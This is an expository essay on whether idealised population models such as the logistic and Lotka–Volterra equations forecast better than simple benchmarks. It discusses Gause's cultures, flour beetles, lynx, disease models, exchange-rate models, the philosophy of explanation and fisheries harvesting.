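A model's comparison between two scenarios can also be wrong, and forecast accuracy is only indirect evidence of whether it is right. If people take fewer precautions when a measure reduces deaths, part of the measure's benefit disappears, and a compartment model that omits this reaction will overstate the benefit. Nobody observes the same epidemic both with and without the measure, so evidence for the estimated difference has to come from elsewhere, such as vaccine trials or comparisons of similar regions that acted at different times.

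## Populations that idealised models forecast well

Some idealised models have forecast populations well, mostly in the laboratory and occasionally in the field. But researchers have rarely tested these models against a no-change forecast, which repeats the last count. For each model, we therefore need to check what it beat and whether a no-change forecast would have been harder to beat.

### Gause's cultures

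*The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes how the biologist Georgy Gause grew the single-celled animal *Paramecium caudatum* in small test tubes. He put five animals into half a cubic centimetre of nutrient medium and counted them every day for six days. The average of 63 counts levelled off around the fourth day, and a logistic curve with a growth rate of 2.309 per day and a ceiling of 375 passed close to it.

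This match is a fit rather than a forecast, because Gause chose r and K after the cultures had reached their plateau. He also did not compare the curve with a simpler rule. But suppose he had used the same r and K to predict a second batch of tubes that grew just like the first. The table uses his fitted curve as the second batch's outcome.

| Day | Fitted curve | Logistic forecast from five animals | No change |
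|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | 137 | 217 | 5 |
| 3 | 319 | 350 | 5 |
| 4 | 369 | 372 | 5 |

The logistic forecast runs about nine hours ahead of Gause's curve. Traced back to the start, his curve gives about two animals, although he put in five. The animals may have needed some time in the new medium before they divided at full speed. The no-change forecast is therefore closer on the first day, but the logistic forecast is much closer from the second day. Restarting the logistic forecast from the first day's count would remove most of its remaining error.

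The forecast works because a second tube with the same volume and food has the same ceiling as the first. At first, even a rough estimate of the ceiling would be enough. With 137 animals on day two, any estimate between 137 and about 700 gives a better forecast for day three than assuming no change. For the next day's forecast, the upper limit falls to about 430.

Gause did not regard a good fit as proof of the mechanism. In experiments with yeast, he directly measured how much crowding slowed growth, and the result agreed with the value he calculated from the logistic equation. He also noted that in some species the two halves of the S-shaped growth curve have different shapes.

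### Flour beetles under manipulation

Experiments with the flour beetle *Tribolium* tested a model more severely, because the researchers used it to predict what would happen when they changed the death rate. Flour beetles are cannibals. Larvae and adults eat eggs, and adults eat pupae. The LPA model, named after larvae, pupae and adults, treats this as the only effect of crowding:

L(t + 1) = bA(t)·e^(−c₁L(t) − c₂A(t))

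P(t + 1) = (1 − m)L(t)

A(t + 1) = P(t)·e^(−c₃A(t)) + (1 − d)A(t)

Here L is the number of feeding larvae, P the number of pupae and other beetles between the larval and adult stages, and A the number of adults. One step lasts two weeks. Each adult would produce b larvae if no beetle ate any eggs, and the exponential terms are the chances that an egg or a pupa escapes being eaten. Larvae and adults die from other causes at rates m and d.

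In *Transitions in population dynamics*, Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (1997) used parameters estimated from older beetle counts. With these values, the equations predict that raising the adult death rate changes the pattern of population change as well as the number of beetles. At a very low death rate, the population settles at a steady size. At moderate rates it alternates between high and low counts, at higher rates it settles again, and when nearly all adults die at each time step it fluctuates without exactly repeating.

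To test this, Dennis and colleagues kept 24 cultures of each of two genetic strains in half-pint milk bottles and counted them every two weeks for 36 weeks. From week 12, they removed or added adults to set the adult death rate at 4, 27, 50, 73 or 96 percent per interval, and left some cultures alone as controls. The predicted sequence appeared, though at somewhat higher death rates, because these strains produced fewer larvae than the beetles in the older data. For one strain, even a 96 percent death rate was just below the range in which the population never settles.

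Dennis and colleagues then estimated the parameters again from half of the cultures and predicted the counts in the other half two weeks ahead, starting each prediction from the latest count. The average error differed significantly from zero in five of the 72 held-out series, and chance alone would produce three or four. In the cultures used for fitting, a typical prediction for one strain was off by 33 larvae, 8 pupae and 6 adults, and they describe the held-out predictions as similarly close.

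The error analysis covers the size, bias and pattern of the model's errors, but doesn't compare the model with a no-change forecast, which repeats the last count. The fitted equations suggest that, with that strain's parameters and an adult death rate of 50 percent, the number of larvae would alternate between about 8 and 234, so a no-change forecast would be off by about 226 every time. It would have been much more accurate in the cultures whose numbers had settled.

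Counting the life stages separately also helps forecasting, because most of the pupae in the next count are already present as larvae. Similarly, most of the Americans over ten in 1970 were already alive when Davis made his forecast in 1960.

In *Chaotic dynamics in an insect population*, Costantino, Desharnais and colleagues used the model to design a second experiment. They kept the adult death rate high and varied the rate at which new adults joined the population. As predicted, the cultures went from equilibrium through cycles to chaos.

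In a fuller analysis, *Estimating Chaos and Complex Dynamics in an Insect Population*, Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (2001) tested how certain the chaos was. They estimated the model's parameters from 2,000 artificial data sets made by reshuffling its errors. For one treatment, over 83 percent of the estimates implied chaos, and the rest implied long cycles. The deterministic equations accounted for at least 90 percent of the variability in the counts. This is a strong result, but such a percentage normally measures how much better the model predicts than a forecast that uses the average count, rather than one that uses the last count.

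All of these predictions were for one step ahead, starting from accurate counts. Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues made the task more like field ecology in *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*. They took 21 beetle series of 41 counts each, added random errors of about 20 percent, fitted the LPA model to the first 32 counts and forecast the last nine without restarting the model from new counts.

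For larvae, the model forecast better than model-free state-space reconstruction up to 12 weeks ahead. Neither method was clearly better for pupae or adults. In one example, the model's adult forecasts were no better than the average of the data used to fit it. The study used that average as its simple benchmark and did not test the last count as a forecast. Over the first four to six weeks, the best forecasts came from hybrids that kept some of the model's three equations and used model-free forecasts for the other stages. One likely reason is that the full model required estimating seven quantities, while the simplest hybrid required only one.

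### Canadian lynx

Fur-trade records of Canadian lynx from 1821 to 1934 show a cycle of roughly ten years. In 2004 the statisticians Cavan Reilly and Angelique Zeringue fitted a predator-prey model to the first 80 years and forecast the other 34. They used the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which H is the number of prey, here mostly hares, and Y the number of lynx:

dH/dt = aH − bHY

dY/dt = cHY − mY

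In the model, prey multiply exponentially except for those that lynx eat, and lynx multiply in proportion to what they catch. The model's forecast had a root mean squared error of 1,480 lynx. A standard time-series model with more than twice as many parameters had an error of 1,600, even though the data used to fit it included the 34 test years.

Neither figure measures how well a simple rule would have done, but anyone can calculate this because the record is public and comes with the statistics program R.

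| Forecast for 1901–1934 | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No change from the 387 lynx of 1900 | 2,340 |
| Average of 1821–1900 | 1,825 |
| Counts of 1891–1900, repeated | 1,640 |
| Time-series model fitted to all years | 1,600 |
| Predator-prey model | 1,480 |

The predator-prey model easily beats the no-change forecast, but only because 1900 was close to a low point of the cycle. A forecast that repeats the last ten counts is a better benchmark. A forecaster in 1900 could have chosen it, since the peaks up to then were on average 9.6 years apart. This forecast uses no biology beyond the existence of a cycle, and the model's error is only about 10 percent lower.

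An ecologist objected that the model's biology is poor. In the model, crowding never slows the growth of the hare population, and a lynx never gets full. The model also assumes that the trapping records accurately reflect the populations, although trappers probably worked harder when lynx were plentiful, which would exaggerate the peaks. The estimated parameters would therefore be of little use to someone managing the animals.

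The forecast could still succeed because it depends mainly on the length and height of the cycle. Lotka–Volterra cycles do not shrink over time, so the model continued to predict full swings for 34 years, though their timing was somewhat off. A standard time-series model fitted to only the first 80 years soon predicts the average for every later year.

### Meningococcal disease and Valley fever

Two recent studies report that mechanistic models of a disease forecast better than statistical ones. The first, *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease* (Cascante-Vega, Galanti and colleagues, 2023), covers a rare but dangerous infection with a bacterium that many healthy people carry. Its model divides the United States population into people without the bacterium, carriers and patients. In one version of the model, nothing depends on the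 season. In a second, contact between people varies with the season, and in a third, a carrier's risk of falling ill does.

The researchers forecast monthly cases from 2006 to 2020, one to six months ahead. All three versions of the model beat ARIMA and SARIMA, two standard time-series models that forecast from past values and past errors. The seasonal versions had a small unfair advantage because the researchers took the length of the seasonal cycle from the whole record, including the years they were forecasting. The version without seasons beat both standard models without this advantage.

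The three versions made almost equally accurate point forecasts, so the seasonal mechanism can't explain much of the model's advantage. The monthly updating they share probably matters more. Each month, a statistical filter adjusted the model's parameters and its numbers of carriers and patients to the latest case count. In the best-fitting version, the estimated share of carriers fell from 6.0 percent before 2011, when a booster vaccination for teenagers began, to 1.6 percent afterwards. The filter could follow this change even though the model has no term for vaccination.

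Cascante-Vega and colleagues report no comparison with the no-change forecast. Their ARIMA model forecasts changes from the latest value, so it is a no-change forecast with extra coefficients. When records are short or noisy, such coefficients can make forecasts less accurate, as they did for many animal counts. Beating ARIMA is therefore weaker evidence that a model forecasts well than beating the no-change forecast.

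The second study concerns Valley fever, which people catch by inhaling the spores of a soil fungus. In *Predicting Valley Fever Outbreaks*, Reckell, Sterner and colleagues (2026) built a model for Arizona in stages and forecast monthly cases for 2021, 2022 and 2023, using all the data from before each year. They compared its forecasts with those of a regression on temperature, dust and the rainfall 18 and 24 months earlier.

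| Mechanistic model | Forecasts compared with the regression |
|---|---|
| Fungus grows on dead matter up to a ceiling, with or without a separate spore stage | Worse |
| Growth also depends on temperature and soil moisture | About equal |
| Wild animals also spread the fungus and feed it when they die | Better |

A logistic limit on the fungus was thus not enough even to match the benchmark, and the model also needed weather data. The final improvement is harder to interpret because Reckell and colleagues had no counts of wild animals and estimated the animals' breeding and deaths from the human cases. The new equation may describe real animals or just give the model a more flexible seasonal pattern.

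The improvement was statistically significant in pooled results for the state and three of its counties. But the state total includes those counties, so the test counts many cases twice and probably overstates the significance. The regression and the weather-driven models also used weather data from the months being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have. The study reports no simple benchmark. For a seasonal disease forecast a year ahead, the case count from the same month of the previous year would be a fairer benchmark than the last count.

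### Simulated populations and real doves

*Incorporating non-linear mechanistic dynamics into spatio-temporal models via the SPDE approach* reports the only success here that uses the logistic equation itself to forecast animal populations. The researchers simulated ten years of a spreading population, fitted four models to the first five years and forecast the rest. The logistic model had a mean squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.11, 0.16 and 0.53 for the three statistical models. It had an advantage because the same logistic model had generated the data. The comparison did not include a no-change forecast.

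The researchers fitted the model to counts of the Eurasian collared dove, an invasive bird in the United States, from 269 survey routes between 1998 and 2003. They held no years back, so this test on real data was not a forecast. They estimated a ceiling of 13 doves per route, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 14.

Such a narrow interval is not very reassuring, because the paper cites work showing that spatial logistic models can give precise but wrong estimates when the true growth is not logistic. The estimated growth rate of 1.65 per year is also surprisingly high. It would multiply a small population by more than five in a year, so each pair would have to raise more than eight surviving young even if no adults died. An earlier study that assumed exponential growth estimated rates between 0 and 0.3 from the same survey.

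### How far ahead a perfect model helps

Even a model with the right equation and parameters has a forecast limit, the horizon at which its forecast is no longer better than a chosen benchmark or its error exceeds what the user can accept. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited*, calculated this limit for a Ricker model of a population near its ceiling, outside the chaotic range. The growth rate and the ceiling varied randomly by about 3 percent from one generation to the next.

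They simulated one population as the truth and forecast it with the same equation, using 1,000 simulations that started almost exactly at the true population size. They compared the forecast with the long-run distribution, the range of sizes the model produces far in the future. From one starting point, the forecast lost its advantage over this benchmark after nine generations. This limit varied widely between starting points, and its average over many of them was 22 generations by one method and 16 by another.

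A simpler model helps explain why the limit varies so much. Suppose that a fraction f of any gap between the population and its ceiling remains after each step, and that random disturbances keep the population fluctuating with variance V. The earlier results for a stationary series give an expected squared error after h steps of V for the long-run average and 2V(1 − f^h) for the no-change forecast. The perfect model's expected squared error is V(1 − f^(2h)). With f = 0.9, the perfect model's error compares with the two benchmarks as follows.

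| Steps ahead | Share of the average's squared error | Share of the no-change forecast's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 95% |
| 5 | 65% | 80% |
| 10 | 88% | 67% |
| 20 | 99% | 56% |

The perfect model's advantage over the long-run average never quite disappears, but it becomes so small that which forecast is closer in a particular run is a matter of chance. Its advantage over the no-change forecast grows with the horizon, until its squared error is half as large. So even with a forecast limit of nine generations, the model still does better on average than the no-change forecast from the tenth generation on.

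The limit also depends on how much error the user accepts. In a second example, Wesselkamp and colleagues forecast the height of five tree species with a forest model. Raising the accepted error from one productivity class to two would extend the limit to the end of the simulation for three of the species.

A model with estimated parameters can become less accurate than the average, because an error in the estimate of the carrying capacity, K, persists however far ahead the forecast extends.

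### Conditions for a good forecast

A logistic forecast benefits most when the population's ceiling is known from other evidence, as when one batch of Gause's tubes shows the ceiling for a second batch. Without such evidence, it helps if the population is already near its ceiling. But by then the last count is also a good forecast, so the model needs a much more accurate estimate of the ceiling to beat it.

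An idealised model can forecast well only if the population's surroundings stay stable or the forecaster can follow their changes. The beetles lived in a dark incubator at a constant temperature and received fresh food every two weeks, so parameters from one month still applied in the next. The meningococcal model was used where surroundings weren't controlled, so it relied on monthly corrections. Such corrections can keep forecasts in line with gradual changes, but they don't help to predict sudden ones.

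The population's own dynamics should also be strong compared with the noise. In the alternating beetle cultures, the swing of about 226 larvae was roughly seven times the model's typical error. The lynx cycle was less regular but still visible for decades. A strong pattern also helps forecasting rules that contain no biology, as the repeated lynx counts and the cyclic salmon show. This condition alone therefore doesn't favour a mechanistic model.

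There must be enough data for the number of parameters. For each strain, Dennis and colleagues had counts of three stages at each of 144 two-week steps, and they used these to estimate five biological parameters and the size of the noise. Many of the wild-animal series had only 20 counts in total. Replicates are especially valuable because they show how populations with the same parameters behave under different random disturbances. A longer record of one population also adds information, but the population's parameters are more likely to change over a longer period.

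Finally, the forecast horizon has to suit the population and the benchmark. If a population fluctuates around its ceiling, the horizon should be short enough that the present count still helps predict later ones. Otherwise, the long-run average will be as accurate as the model. A population that is still growing needs a horizon long enough for the expected growth to stand out from the noise, because over shorter periods the last count is a forecast that is hard to improve on.

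The field successes met these conditions only in part, and their advantages were smaller or less certain than those in the laboratory. In the beetle experiments, the model also correctly predicted that a population alternating between many and few larvae would settle down if enough additional adults died, which a rule based only on past counts could not have predicted.

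## What a lost forecast says about an explanation

In the beetle experiments, researchers changed a death rate and then saw the pattern that their equations predicted. Researchers tested most of the other models only by comparing their forecasts with later counts, and many did worse than the no-change forecast. A model that does worse sometimes also explains the population badly, but even the true logistic equation can do worse, so a poor forecast alone doesn't show that the explanation is bad.

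### Explaining, predicting and describing

Shmueli defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations. Predictive modelling uses a statistical model or algorithm to predict new or future observations, whether or not it represents causes. Descriptive modelling summarises data compactly and relies on causal theory only loosely or not at all.

Pearl and Reed used one logistic curve to describe the United States population between censuses, to propose a law of its growth and to forecast its ceiling. The forecast failed badly after 1950, but a statistician could still use the curve to estimate the population of 1855, because it passes close to the counts of 1850 and 1860. It is unclear, though, how much the failed forecast counts against the proposed law of growth.

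Shmueli attributes part of the gap between explaining and predicting to measurement. A theory is about concepts such as crowding, but the data contain only measurable substitutes, such as the number of birds seen along a survey route. If competition for food slows the population's growth but the counts measure that competition poorly, the theory would be right and a forecast based on the counts could still be bad.

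### Does an explanation have to predict?

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same structure. On their account, we explain an event by deriving it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. The same derivation made before the event would have been a prediction, so explanation and prediction differ only in timing. Shmueli traces much of the later confusion between explaining and predicting to their paper.

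The logistic model fits Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme well. The equation is the law, and the starting number, r and K are the circumstances. A biologist could use the same argument to explain the growth of one batch of Gause's *Paramecium* and to predict the growth of the next. For a wild herd, however, the value of K may become clear only after the herd has levelled off. The biologist can then derive the whole curve, including its early years. Hempel and Oppenheim may be right about the form of the argument, but a forecaster couldn't have used it in those early years because K wasn't yet known.

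The philosopher Michael Scriven objected in 1959 that some good explanations could not have been predictions. His best-known example is paresis, a late complication that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, yet the best prediction for any untreated patient is that paresis will not develop. Hempel replied that syphilis alone is not an adequate explanation, because it doesn't explain why this patient developed paresis and others did not.

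Crowding can produce a similar case. Suppose a crowded herd starves only in a hard winter, and hard winters come one year in ten. After a crash, a biologist can correctly say that the herd was too large for the winter food supply. A forecast of "no crash" would still be right nine years out of ten. Hempel would include the hard winter in the explanation, but the forecaster did not know it was coming. Whichever philosopher one follows, the missed crash shows only that the forecaster knew too little in advance, and it is no evidence that crowding was harmless.

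Accurate prediction without explanation is easier to find. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and the no-change forecast can be accurate even if nobody has studied the population's births and deaths. Hempel later defended only one half of the original claim, namely that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction.

In a 1953 essay on method, the economist Milton Friedman argued that one should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain, and that unrealistic assumptions don't count against it. On this view, leaving out age and migration doesn't count against the logistic model, but a lost forecast is a serious objection to it.

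Judging an explanation by a single forecast makes the result depend too much on circumstances. The logistic would pass for the United States from 1910 to 1950 and fail from 1950 on. In the constructed population with a misjudged ceiling, we would reject the true equation in favour of the false assumption that nothing changes. Friedman's position is more plausible because he did not limit predictions to forecasts of the future. They can also concern past events that nobody has yet checked, and what would happen under stated conditions.

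For any fixed r and K, the logistic model predicts that growth per head falls as the population rises, so this prediction can be tested without estimating the ceiling, K. During the American baby boom, growth per head rose as the population grew. This is better evidence against a fixed logistic law for the United States than the errors in the forecast totals, because a wrong value of K could have produced those errors but not the rise in growth per head.

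### How a false model can explain

Nobody believes that the logistic equation is literally true of any wild population, so if it explains anything, a false model can be explanatory. In a 1966 essay on model building in population biology, the ecologist Richard Levins argued that modellers cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together and must sacrifice one. The logistic sacrifices realism. It is general enough to apply to both yeast and people, and precise in that it gives exact numbers for both. Those numbers can still be inaccurate, as Pearl and Reed's ceiling of 197.27 million for the US population was.

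Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that make different simplifications, and to trust the results they share. In both the logistic and the Gompertz model, a population grows fastest at an intermediate size, which is half the ceiling in the logistic and about 37 percent of it in the Gompertz. The shared result, that growth peaks at an intermediate size, looks fairly robust. The ceiling is not, since the two curves gave widely different values for the United States. Growth eventually stops in both models, but this is no evidence that real growth will stop, because both models assume it.

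The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Michael Strevens have each proposed a reason why leaving things out of a model can be harmless or even helpful. Weisberg describes a kind of idealisation that keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon. Strevens argues that an idealised model can explain an outcome if the features it distorts make no difference to that outcome. In both accounts, it matters exactly what one is trying to explain.

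The logistic model leaves out age, which probably doesn't matter for explaining why Gause's *Paramecium* stopped multiplying. But an explanation of why flour beetles alternate between many and few larvae has to include life stages, because larvae and adults eat the eggs. The logistic differential equation can't produce such a cycle, because its solutions approach the ceiling smoothly. The model also leaves out the main reason the American population grew so fast in the 1950s, which was that more people married, and they married younger.

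This also explains why forecasting can be harder than explaining. A forecast of next year's total has to allow for everything that will noticeably change it, while an explanation of why growth slowed needs only the causes that slowed it. But Strevens's condition is hard to check, because modellers rarely know beforehand whether what they leave out makes a difference.

### Northcott: no explanation without empirical success

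Northcott (2017), in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, argues that only empirical success can show that an idealisation is harmless. He begins with the Newtonian model of a cannonball dropped from a tower, which treats the ball as a point and ignores the air. The model predicts the fall accurately, and this accuracy is the reason to believe that it has identified the cause. If a model predicts nothing successfully, there is no such reason. In his view, scientists who keep a theoretical model despite its poor predictions, hoping that it will at least explain, usually end up with neither prediction nor explanation.

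One of his two main cases is the 2012 American presidential election. Several forecasters who combined opinion polls predicted the winner in every state and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of Barack Obama's national vote share. This took skill, for example in correcting for polls that over-represented women or for a polling company's usual lean. But their method explains Obama's victory only in the trivial sense that most voters already intended to vote for him.

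Political scientists have also built election models from "fundamentals" such as economic growth and incumbency. These models could explain a result if they were right. On average, the best of them miss the governing party's vote share by 2 to 3 percentage points, or the gap between the candidates by about 5, and they often predict the wrong winner. Fewer than 20 elections have good enough data, and models based on national output, household income, jobs or share prices predict about equally well. Northcott concludes that there is no good reason to believe any of them identifies the true causes, especially as nobody can run experiments on elections.

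His other case is weather forecasting, where seven-day forecasts had become as reliable as three-day forecasts were twenty years earlier. Better data and faster computers were important, but forecasters also changed their models in ways that did not follow from physical theory. In one version of the European weather centre's model, a realistic setting for the height of mountains slowed the winds too little. The modellers doubled the setting, which made it less realistic but improved the forecasts. They also left out the exchange of heat between ocean and atmosphere in one set of simulations because including it made the results slightly worse.

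The election case is good evidence that accurate prediction is possible without explanation. The weather case is less clear, because weather models still rely at their core on Newton's equations for moving air. It shows that theory alone was not enough, but does not show that forecasters could have done without it. The best models of lake temperature also relied on physics.

Northcott also describes how philosophers and scientists who put mechanisms first reply. They argue that predicting a particular case may require including every passing influence, but scientists are more interested in causes that recur in many places. A mechanism such as crowding could therefore be worth knowing even if models of it predict hardly any single population accurately.

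His position is more moderate than his slogan, "No empirical success, no explanation", might suggest. He accepts that a model can identify some of the causes correctly and still forecast badly because other causes interfere, but the evidence for the causes it identifies must then come from somewhere else, such as a controlled experiment. He also allows explanations after the fact. For example, a tennis player who did not expect to win can explain the win by the opponent's injury, as long as the injury really happened and decided the match.

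Such evidence exists for the logistic in some cases. Gause measured directly how much crowding slowed the growth of yeast, so a poor forecast for one yeast culture would not be a good reason to doubt that crowding matters there. His measurement is much weaker evidence about the American population, whose growth depended on marriage and immigration. The early success of Pearl and Reed's curve adds little evidence that crowding mattered, because rules without crowding did almost as well. As with the election models, when several different models succeed about equally, their success is weak evidence for any particular cause.

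### Finding out what failed

A forecast combines an equation with estimated parameters and current data, and assumes that conditions will stay the same. An error in any of these may make the forecast worse than a random walk's, and the implications for the explanation depend on where the error is.

| What failed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | Crowding hardly matters until the population is large, but the model assumes a straight line | Measure growth per head at several population sizes |
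| The parameters | The equation is true, but the estimated ceiling is 50 percent too high | Repeat the forecast with independent estimates |
| The inputs | The forecaster miscounted the animals or did not know the coming weather | Repeat the forecast with the correct values |
| The stability of the setting | The ceiling falls from 1,000 to 600 | Estimate the parameters separately before and after the change |

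A poor forecast counts directly against the explanation only if crowding does not affect growth the way the model assumes. If the carrying capacity has changed, the explanation may still be right about crowding, but it is incomplete without a reason for the change.

In the constructed case, for example, the forecaster who put the ceiling at 1,500 did worse than the no-change forecast. Suppose similar land nearby supports 1,000 animals. Repeating the forecast with that ceiling gives exactly the true number, so the mistake was in the parameter. Taking the ceiling from later counts of the same herd would be a weaker check, because even a curve with the wrong shape can come close to the counts used to choose its parameters.

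A forecast can also lose by bad luck when the data are noisy. Even a perfect model loses some comparisons with the no-change forecast, so these checks need many forecasts. The checks also use information from after the forecast date, so they can show why a forecast failed but could not have helped a forecaster prevent the failure.

### The exchange-rate models of Meese and Rogoff

The economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff ran two of these checks on exchange rate models, which explained a currency's price by differences between two countries in money supply, output, interest rates, expected inflation and trade balance. The models had seemed to fit the 1970s well. *Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) compared their forecasts with those of a random walk for the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and an average of currencies. No model forecast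 better than the random walk at one to twelve months ahead.

Uncertainty about the inputs can't explain the exchange-rate models' failure, because the models were given the inputs' actual later values. To forecast the exchange rate six months ahead, a model used the interest rates and money supplies of that later month, which no real forecaster could have known. It is as if an ecologist knew next year's rainfall and food supply exactly and still could not forecast the size of a herd better than by repeating the last count.

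Poor coefficient estimates were another possible cause, since the models had less than ten years of data. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) therefore tried a wide range of values from theory and earlier research for most of the coefficients instead of estimating them. The models still did poorly up to a year ahead, which left their form or the stability of the relationships as the likely problem. Meese and Rogoff examined the assumptions the models shared but could not identify one main cause.

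People sometimes exaggerate the result. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, points out that the two studies showed only that the random walk was no worse than the models, not that it was better. The models also seemed to outperform the random walk in forecasts more than two years ahead.

*Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think* (Engel, Mark and West, 2007), the paper that Rogoff was discussing, argued that beating a random walk is too strict a condition for accepting a model. Today's exchange rate already reflects what traders expect to happen to money supplies and interest rates. Under plausible assumptions, this makes the rate move almost like a random walk even if the model is true, so the model would forecast changes badly.

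Rogoff replies that this argument can explain why nobody forecasts exchange rates well, but not why the models failed even when they were given the actual later values of their inputs. If a model is right about what moves the exchange rate, it should at least fit once those movements are known. That failure has to come from unstable parameters, a wrong specification or some similar problem. So a test with the actual inputs is closer to a test of the explanation, because an ordinary forecast also tests whether the causes are predictable.

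### Where the result stands now

Recent studies suggest that the relationships changed over time. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) uses a model with interest rates, inflation, the American trade balance and measures of financial risk. The model accounted for 24 to 38 percent of the variation in the dollar's monthly changes against seven currencies from 1999 to 2023. A nearly identical model accounted for only 5 to 14 percent from 1973 to 1998, and many of its coefficients had the wrong sign.

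They also repeated the 1983 test, again with the actual later inputs. At first the model was mostly no better than the random walk, but by the end of the period it was significantly better for all seven currencies. They think this changed because central banks began to target inflation credibly, which left less room for self-fulfilling expectations. The model still fits the yen and the Swiss franc poorly, perhaps because investors buy these currencies in a crisis, as they do dollars.

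Engel and Wu judged "better" by a statistic that corrects for the random walk's advantage of having no coefficients to estimate. The correction makes sense for testing whether the inputs affect the exchange rate, but Rogoff notes that the statistic can be significant even when the model's actual errors are larger than the random walk's. Engel and Wu's result is therefore good evidence that the explanation has improved, but weaker evidence that the forecasts have.

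*A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song, 2025) reports forecasts made using only inputs from before the month being forecast. Economic models with constant coefficients generally still had larger errors than the random walk. When the coefficients could change over time or drop to zero, the same models had smaller errors than the random walk for the pound from late 2000 to mid-2017, but few of the individual differences were statistically significant. A joint test of 84 comparisons was highly significant, but it probably overstates the evidence because the comparisons used the same 200 months and were far from independent.

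*Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that exchange rates are sometimes predictable, but that successes seldom carry over to other currencies and periods. Its own test of machine-learning models covers only 18 months of the Canadian dollar, too short a period to add much evidence. The 1983 finding therefore still largely holds for models with fixed coefficients. The causes in those models do seem to affect exchange rates, though the lost forecasts alone could not have shown this. A population model with a moving ceiling may likewise forecast worse than a random walk even if the causes it includes are real.

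### A question about harvesting

Suppose a manager wants to know how many fish a fleet can take each year without exhausting the stock. The no-change forecast has no term for catches, so it is the same whether the fleet takes none or half of the fish. The manager could subtract the catch from the forecast, but every fish caught would then count as a permanent loss. A stock of 1,000 would be gone after eight years of catching 125, because the rule doesn't include faster growth or breeding when fewer fish remain.

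In the logistic model they do. With a constant yearly harvest H, the equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

The stock holds steady when the harvest equals its natural growth. Natural growth is greatest at N = K/2, where it is rK/4, so rK/4 is the largest harvest the stock can sustain. With r = 0.5 and K = 1,000, that is 125 fish a year from a stock of 500.

The answer is only as accurate as the estimate of K. The table shows what happens to a stock that starts at its true K of 1,000 when the manager knows r but uses different estimates of K.

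| Estimated K | Recommended yearly harvest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62.5 | The stock settles at about 850 |
| 1,000 | 125 | The stock falls gradually towards 500 |
| 1,500 | 187.5 | The stock is gone in about 11 years |

If the manager estimates the ceiling at 1,500, the recommended harvest is larger than the stock's natural growth at any size, so the stock declines to zero. If the estimate is 500 too low, the fleet loses half of the possible catch but the fish survive. A forecast that is 500 fish too high has the same squared error as one that is 500 too low, but the first mistake is much worse for the manager.

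Even the correct ceiling leaves no margin for a poor year. If one reduces the stock from 500 to 450, natural growth falls to just under 124 fish a year. A fleet that continues to take 125 will then wipe out the stock in about 36 years unless someone lowers the quota.

The model also suggests a safer policy. If the fleet takes a fixed proportion h of the current stock per year instead of a fixed number, the stock settles at

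N = K(1 − h/r)

If the harvest rate h is r/2, the population settles at half its ceiling K and gives the maximum sustainable harvest, rK/4, whatever the value of K. The manager has to know r and count the fish regularly, but doesn't need to estimate K. This is a large advantage for a population whose early growth is on record, since early counts contain much more information about r than about K.

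Errors in r also do less damage under this policy. If the manager thinks r is 0.6 when it is 0.5, the fleet takes 30 percent a year instead of 25. The stock then settles at 400 and gives 120 fish a year, only 4 percent below the maximum. Overestimating r by a factor of two, however, would eliminate the stock. Managers of New Zealand's orange roughy made an error in this direction when they set early quotas as if the fish bred quickly. Orange roughy start breeding only at about age thirty, and the stocks were badly depleted by the time this was known.

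Fisheries scientists often have to give such advice with models that forecast poorly. Pennekamp, Adamson and colleagues (2017), in *The practice of prediction*, cite a global data set in which the size of the spawning stock accounted for only 8.8 percent of the variation in the number of young fish. Many stock assessments still use this relationship, which is partly defensible because a manager has to assume something about how catching adults affects later generations. But its weak predictive power is a warning that the assumed effect may be wrong, so a cautious manager would set the harvest well below the calculated maximum.

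You don't always need a mechanism to answer a question about intervention. Northcott mentions chemotherapy drugs whose effectiveness is well established although nobody knows how they work. The evidence comes from trying the treatment. A fisheries manager with records from many similar stocks, harvested at different rates, could also learn how a given rate affects a stock without a theory of crowding. The manager can't learn this from the no-change forecast because it contains neither a mechanism nor any record of past interventions.

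The model that predicts best may also be the wrong one for choosing a policy. For the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, a statistical regression predicted which farms were at risk slightly better than a simulation of the disease's spread, according to Pennekamp and colleagues. The regression would be a reasonable way to decide where to send inspectors. But to compare two culling policies, a government would need a model in which culling changes how the disease spreads afterward.

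### Combining explanation and prediction

Researchers could report how well their explanatory models forecast new data, even when forecasting is not their aim. Few have done so. Shmueli describes a search of 1,072 papers published from 1990 to 2006 in two leading information systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of these built or tested predictive models properly.

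In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) show that a model can fit its data well and still predict poorly. In one of their examples, a regression with 20 weak predictors and 50 people accounts on average for 45 percent of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 2 percent in new data. They recommend judging models by their errors on data not used for fitting, and they expect that more attention to prediction will eventually lead to better explanations. They also acknowledge that the model closest to the truth may not predict best, so prediction error alone isn't enough to choose between explanations.

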